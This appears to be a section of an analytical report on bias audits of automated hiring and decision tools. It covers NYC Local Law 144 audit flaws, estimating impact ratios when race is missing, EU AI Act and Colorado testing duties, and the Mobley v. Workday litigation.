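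When an audit used real data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include some of the same results. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which the rules allow, but an applicant to Pfizer learns little from such a report about Pfizer's own use of the tool.

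In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. These auditors had divided by another group's rate, usually because of how they had combined the data. If group A has a rate of 60%, B 50% and C 42%, the city's formula gives C a ratio of 0.70, but an auditor who divides by B's rate gets 0.84.

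The researchers could find only 13 audit reports from 2024 that followed up on the 25 from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, but not how the tool treated those people.

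Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must be between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. If the tool selected 50 of the group's 100 known applicants and another 50 applicants are unknown, the rate could be anywhere from 33% (50 ÷ 150) to 67% (100 ÷ 150).

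To get a range for the impact ratio, the researchers divided these rates by the highest published rate for any group. They also tried a narrower assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones. Suppose the 100 known applicants above are in group A, and the tool also selected 90 of 150 known applicants in group B, or 60%. The published ratio for group A would be 0.83. Group A makes up 40% of the known applicants, so the narrower assumption assigns it 20 of the 50 unknown ones.

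| Unknown applicants in group A | Possible selection rate for group A | Possible impact ratio | Share of published ratios that could really be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 33% to 67% | 0.56 to 1.11 | 70% |
| 20, in line with the known applicants | 42% to 58% | 0.69 to 0.97 | 28% |

The last column gives the researchers' results for the real audits. Both percentages assume that the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group, so neither estimates how many ratios are actually below 0.8. The researchers preferred the first assumption because it was the least restrictive, but acknowledged that all the unknown applicants are unlikely to come from one group. The second assumption may be too optimistic, since people who decline to give their race may differ from those who answer.

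An auditor with access to the employer's records could do much better than either, because the employer knows whom it selected even when it doesn't know their race. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, group A's selection rate would be lowest if, of those 50, only the 25 rejected applicants belonged to the group, and highest if only the 25 selected applicants did. The range would shrink from 33%–67% to 40%–60%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex.

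### Inferring race from names and addresses

When race is missing, researchers often estimate it from a person's surname and neighbourhood. The usual method starts with the racial mix of people who have that surname, then adjusts it according to where the person lives:

P(race, given surname and area) = P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race) ÷ total

where the total is the sum of the same product for every race. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 4,000 of its white residents. The products are 0.5 × 0.001 and 0.5 × 0.00025, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.0005 ÷ 0.000625, or 80%.

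Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate of a person's race often depends heavily on their address. It tends to be wrong about Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black ones. It also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

Assigning each person to the more likely race mixes the groups and can make a gap look smaller, as when the impact ratio of 0.75 in the earlier example appeared to be 0.84. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined whether the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The agency doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. The researchers kept the probabilities of each taxpayer's race and used them to calculate a range for the gap in audit rates.

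In a hypothetical example of how such a range works, a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two areas. Each applicant has an 80% chance of being Black in the first area and a 20% chance in the second. All other applicants are white. The tool advances 44% of applicants from the first area and 56% from the second.

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
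|---|---|---|---|
| If the tool responds only to area | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0.87 |
| If the tool responds only to race | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

Both rows fit the same data. The figures in the first row come from weighting each applicant by the probability of being Black or white. Those in the second come from drawing a straight line through the two areas' selection rates and extending it to areas that are entirely Black or entirely white. If the tool disadvantages both Black applicants and people from the first area, the true figures are between those in the two rows. The auditor can't tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

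Elzayn and colleagues also estimated a range, finding that the tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Both ends of that range show a large disparity. They checked their assumptions against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Inferring race can therefore reveal a very large disparity that would otherwise go unmeasured, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a ratio is 0.78 or 0.82.

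New York City doesn't allow auditors to use inferred race or sex. The ban has a reasonable basis, since employers could use rough guesses to make their results look better. But an employer that has no demographic records may turn to test data, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires only an explanation of where that data came from. The city could instead let auditors publish a range based on inferred race, clearly separated from the ratios based on what applicants reported.

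### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

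Those companies were also the easiest to check. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit would not have been on those lists.

To find such employers, the city relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to Timko and Schmidt, the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might receive few complaints. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report employers that fail to give notice, but its answers to common questions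 say a complaint should include the tool's name and type, which an applicant who got no notice is unlikely to know.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller found that the department could act on its own and rarely did. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had done little to look for violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is consistent with DLA Piper's.

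Enforcement may now increase. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More enforcement could lead to more audits and more accurate ones. It would not by itself make employers stop using tools with low ratios, because they can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the ratios.

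### Whether the law has changed hiring

Finding out whether the law reduces discrimination would require comparing hiring before and after it took effect, or at similar employers with and without audits. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues did this. Gerchick and colleagues compared the ratios published in some audits from 2023 with those from 2024, but they didn't compare who got jobs. They often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between audits, and some of the later audits appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design made it impossible to know whether it was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

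A 2013 pollution-control experiment by Duflo and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues, provides some causal evidence on mandatory audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings. The researchers had some factories use auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment shows that results can depend on who picks and pays the auditor, but not that audits are better than none, since both groups of factories had audits. New York City bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but one of those companies still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

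The law may also have had effects that published audits don't show. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in the city, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Vendors may have fixed or withdrawn models before an auditor saw them. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

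This defence is plausible, but the evidence for it is also consistent with employers hiding low ratios and continuing to use the tools. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing such a ratio. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 of them find a ratio below 0.8, and 32 of those 40 don't publish. The public will see 68 audits, eight of them with low ratios, whether the 32 employers stopped using the tool or kept using it and hid the results.

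Employers that stopped using the tools may not have reduced discrimination, because they still have to choose among applicants and the law does not require audits of human recruiters. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers were also biased, which the city discovered only because it measured their bias in the same way as the software's.

A researcher with access to employers' records could compare jobs in New York City with jobs at the same companies elsewhere, before and after July 2023. But this comparison would miss one of the improvements that defenders of the law hope for, which is that vendors respond by fixing their models for every customer. The impact ratio might then rise from 0.75 to 0.85 in both New York and Chicago, and the law would appear to have had no effect. Records from a single vendor over several years would show the change, though they would not prove that the law caused it. The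 pymetrics records are like this, but they end in December 2022, about six months before enforcement began.

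## Testing duties in the European Union and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses than New York City's bias audit law, which applies only to hiring and promotion. From December 2, 2027, at the earliest, the Act will require developers to examine their data for bias and test their systems before release. Developers can choose the metric and decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, whereas New York's law specifies the metric that auditors must calculate. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement requires no bias test and relies on notices to consumers, company records and existing discrimination law.

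### What the EU requires before release

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Some are products already subject to safety rules, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others perform tasks listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets welfare. Under the Act, the provider is the organization that develops a system and releases it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

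Under the amended text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and thresholds suited to its purpose and defined in advance. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. Defining the test in advance limits discrimination-hacking, but a provider can still choose a favourable metric at that stage. For example, if Amsterdam had chosen the false discovery rate, it would have found no bias against non-Dutch applicants in its original welfare model.

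The Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. The developer of a tool like Optum's would have to write down that it used cost as a measure of medical need, which might prompt someone to question the choice. But the Act doesn't require a second measure of need, such as a count of chronic conditions, or specify a method for finding input proxies.

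The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. When the system's purpose requires it, the data must also take account of the place and setting of use. Under this rule, pymetrics might have had trouble justifying the use of one broad group of past players to test systems for very different jobs in different countries.

These rules concern the data more than the decisions. A hiring tool might advance too few women because of how the developer built the model, even if women are well represented in the training data and the labels are accurate. Providers must also assess risks to fundamental rights, and they could hardly do that for a hiring tool without comparing its results for men and women. But the articles on risk and data don't expressly require this comparison, and the instructions for deployers must include results for specific groups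 only "when appropriate".

### Who checks the provider

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside assessors have a role in the listed uses only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Some products, including many medical devices, also need an outside assessment.

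A vendor could therefore sell hiring software in the EU before anyone outside the company had checked it for bias, while an employer in New York might need an independent auditor for the same software. Self-assessment is defensible, since the provider has the data and knows the system, and an auditor it pays is not fully independent either. Regulators can also inspect the provider's documentation, but New York's experience suggests that an agency with few resources may rarely do so.

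Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognized, regulators presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing from the German standards institute, dates the draft on managing bias, prEN 18283, to November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and from design choices, and describes its subject as bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording may exclude only deliberate differences, such as those in software designed for women's health. But a company could argue that a gap its own specification allows is not unwanted.

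The related drafts leave similar choices to the provider. One includes metrics for how representative a dataset is, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Another requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). An existing technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), lists equalized odds, demographic parity and other metrics.

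The standards may therefore make tests more consistent without settling which metric matters most or how large a disparity is too large. *Standardised bias?* calls bias a highly contested concept, which makes agreement in standards bodies difficult. Equinet's 2025 guide for Europe's equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, also discusses ambiguous thresholds and gaps in the data needed to measure bias.

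### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which a provider may need for a bias test. These restrictions don't cover sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The extended permission already applies, so companies can use it to prepare for the later duties.

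The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep this condition. An organization may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. It must also secure the data, limit access to it and record its reasons for using it.

Two other conditions protect privacy but could make good testing harder. The organization must not give other parties access to the data, which could keep an outside auditor from examining it directly. The auditor might have to rely on the organization's staff to run the tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The organization must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. If the correction then failed in use, as Amsterdam's did, the developer could not go back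 to the deleted data to find out what had changed.

The extended permission does not create a duty to test. A company that doesn't ask applicants about their ethnicity also doesn't have to start, and without that data it cannot compare results across ethnic groups.

### Monitoring after release

Providers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and reviewing information about how their systems perform in use, and correct any problems they find. If a system leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, the provider must report it as a serious incident.

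Requiring monitoring after release improves on a single test before release, but the Act's definition of monitoring doesn't mention comparing demographic groups. The Digital Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The European Union said the change would give providers flexibility to suit monitoring to their organizations. That is reasonable, since a hospital and a welfare agency need different plans, but it also lets a provider concentrate on complaints and overall accuracy without comparing groups.

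Even a willing provider may lack the necessary information. The vendor of a hiring tool knows the tool's scores, but only the employer knows whom it hired and how they performed.

The Act also requires systems to be designed so that people can override them and stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much. But awareness of a tool's limits would have done little to reduce the racial gap in Kentucky, which arose mostly because judges in different places followed the recommendations at different rates.

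### The postponed dates

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for products, because the standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The draft standard on quality management, for example, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. A later vote closed in June, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the standard as not harmonized, meaning it was not yet officially recognized under the Act.

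Systems already on the market have even longer, because the duties will apply to them only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A vendor that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell new copies in 2029 without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. But a tool can start to disadvantage a group without any change in design if the mix of applicants changes.

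### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further than the EU in one respect, because it made preventing discrimination a duty in itself. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. It also required deployers to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and soon after any substantial change, that described the system's purpose and data, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them.

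The act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* first postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The AI company x.AI challenged the act in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

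Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. Companies must tell people when they use such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

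| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Provider defines metrics and thresholds before testing | Deployer lists the metrics it used | None required |
| Proxies | Provider examines data for bias and explains what they measure | Deployer assesses foreseeable risks of discrimination | Developer describes categories of training data and known limitations |
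| Real use | Provider monitors the system after release | Deployer reviews the system for discrimination every year | People can ask for a human review after an adverse decision |

The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general will enforce it, but until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

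### Whether notice can replace testing

Businesses had criticized the 2024 act's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM. The act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive". Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump objected that Colorado's 2024 act might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

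That last objection is too broad. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced racial bias by giving their model a better label, which also made its results reflect patients' health more accurately. But when base rates differ, equalizing selection rates can mean treating people with the same risk differently. The 2024 act also did not specify which metric showed that a company had taken reasonable care. Critics could also point to New York, where some employers apparently met the audit requirement with reports that revealed almost nothing.

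The new law gives people a way to challenge a particular decision, which an impact assessment can't do. If a lender's software rejected an applicant because of another person's debt, the applicant could have the mistake corrected, whether or not it had anything to do with race.

But an explanation given to one person can't reveal a pattern across a group. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 600 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Each rejected woman might get an accurate explanation, such as a gap in her work history, without learning that the tool rejected women more often. The explanation may also leave out the real reason, as it did in the résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks. A human reviewer who sees one file at a time can't see the pattern either.

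The new law requires companies to keep, for at least three years, only the records that show their compliance, and it doesn't require them to measure results by race, sex or age. Its biggest weakness is that a company could comply without ever finding out whether its software disadvantages a group. Colorado's 2024 act, which it replaced, never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether that act's impact assessments would have done better.

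### Liability after release and *Mobley v. Workday*

Instead of requiring a test, a law can let people sue if they suffer discrimination. In theory, the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to test without a regulator choosing the metric. SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue, but it says how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in cases under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This would make it harder for vendors to pass the cost of their own discrimination on to customers.

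*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of whether a vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday supplies the software to employers, who make the hires. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could plausibly be the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

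In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claims, which lets applicants aged 40 or over join the same case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage. Lin found he had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She did not decide whether different employers' use of the software harmed older people in the same way, leaving that question for later.

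Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The relevant passage forbids employers from classifying "employees" in ways that harm them, and two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't protect applicants. According to HR Dive, the California district court had decided the opposite in 2017, but Workday argued that the Supreme Court undermined that decision when it later ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reported that AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a group for older Americans, asked the court to reject Workday's argument.

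In March 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the claims. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, this was a smaller victory than some coverage suggested. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the claims would be legally valid if everything in the complaint were true. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), Lin also allowed claims under California law in June, although Workday had argued that the law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs.

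As of June 2026, the case was going ahead, but the court had ruled only on allegations and had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. More than three years after Mobley sued, it had yet to decide whether the software disadvantaged older applicants. A lawsuit can compensate people for harm and force a company to hand over records that outsiders could not otherwise see. But it is a slow way to discover a biased model, and it can't start until an applicant suspects discrimination.

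### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Lawsuits also depend on what the law counts as discrimination. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and telling agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on job discrimination in June 2026.

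Like the Office of Legal Counsel, the order argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race, and *Ricci* shows that this can happen. But employers can also respond by dropping requirements unrelated to the job, like those in *Griggs*. Dropping them doesn't require treating anyone differently by race. Without disparate-impact liability, people excluded by such requirements would need evidence of intent, which is hard to find when a model has learned the pattern from data.

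An executive order can't repeal the 1991 statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over race and sex. But they can no longer count on support from the EEOC, which backed Mobley early in his case and now has instructions to give such claims low priority. That support matters because the agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates, whereas an applicant normally can't get them until a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss.

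The order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. A successful challenge on that ground would weaken Colorado's new approach, because the state has dropped its testing duty and now relies on existing law to address discrimination by software.
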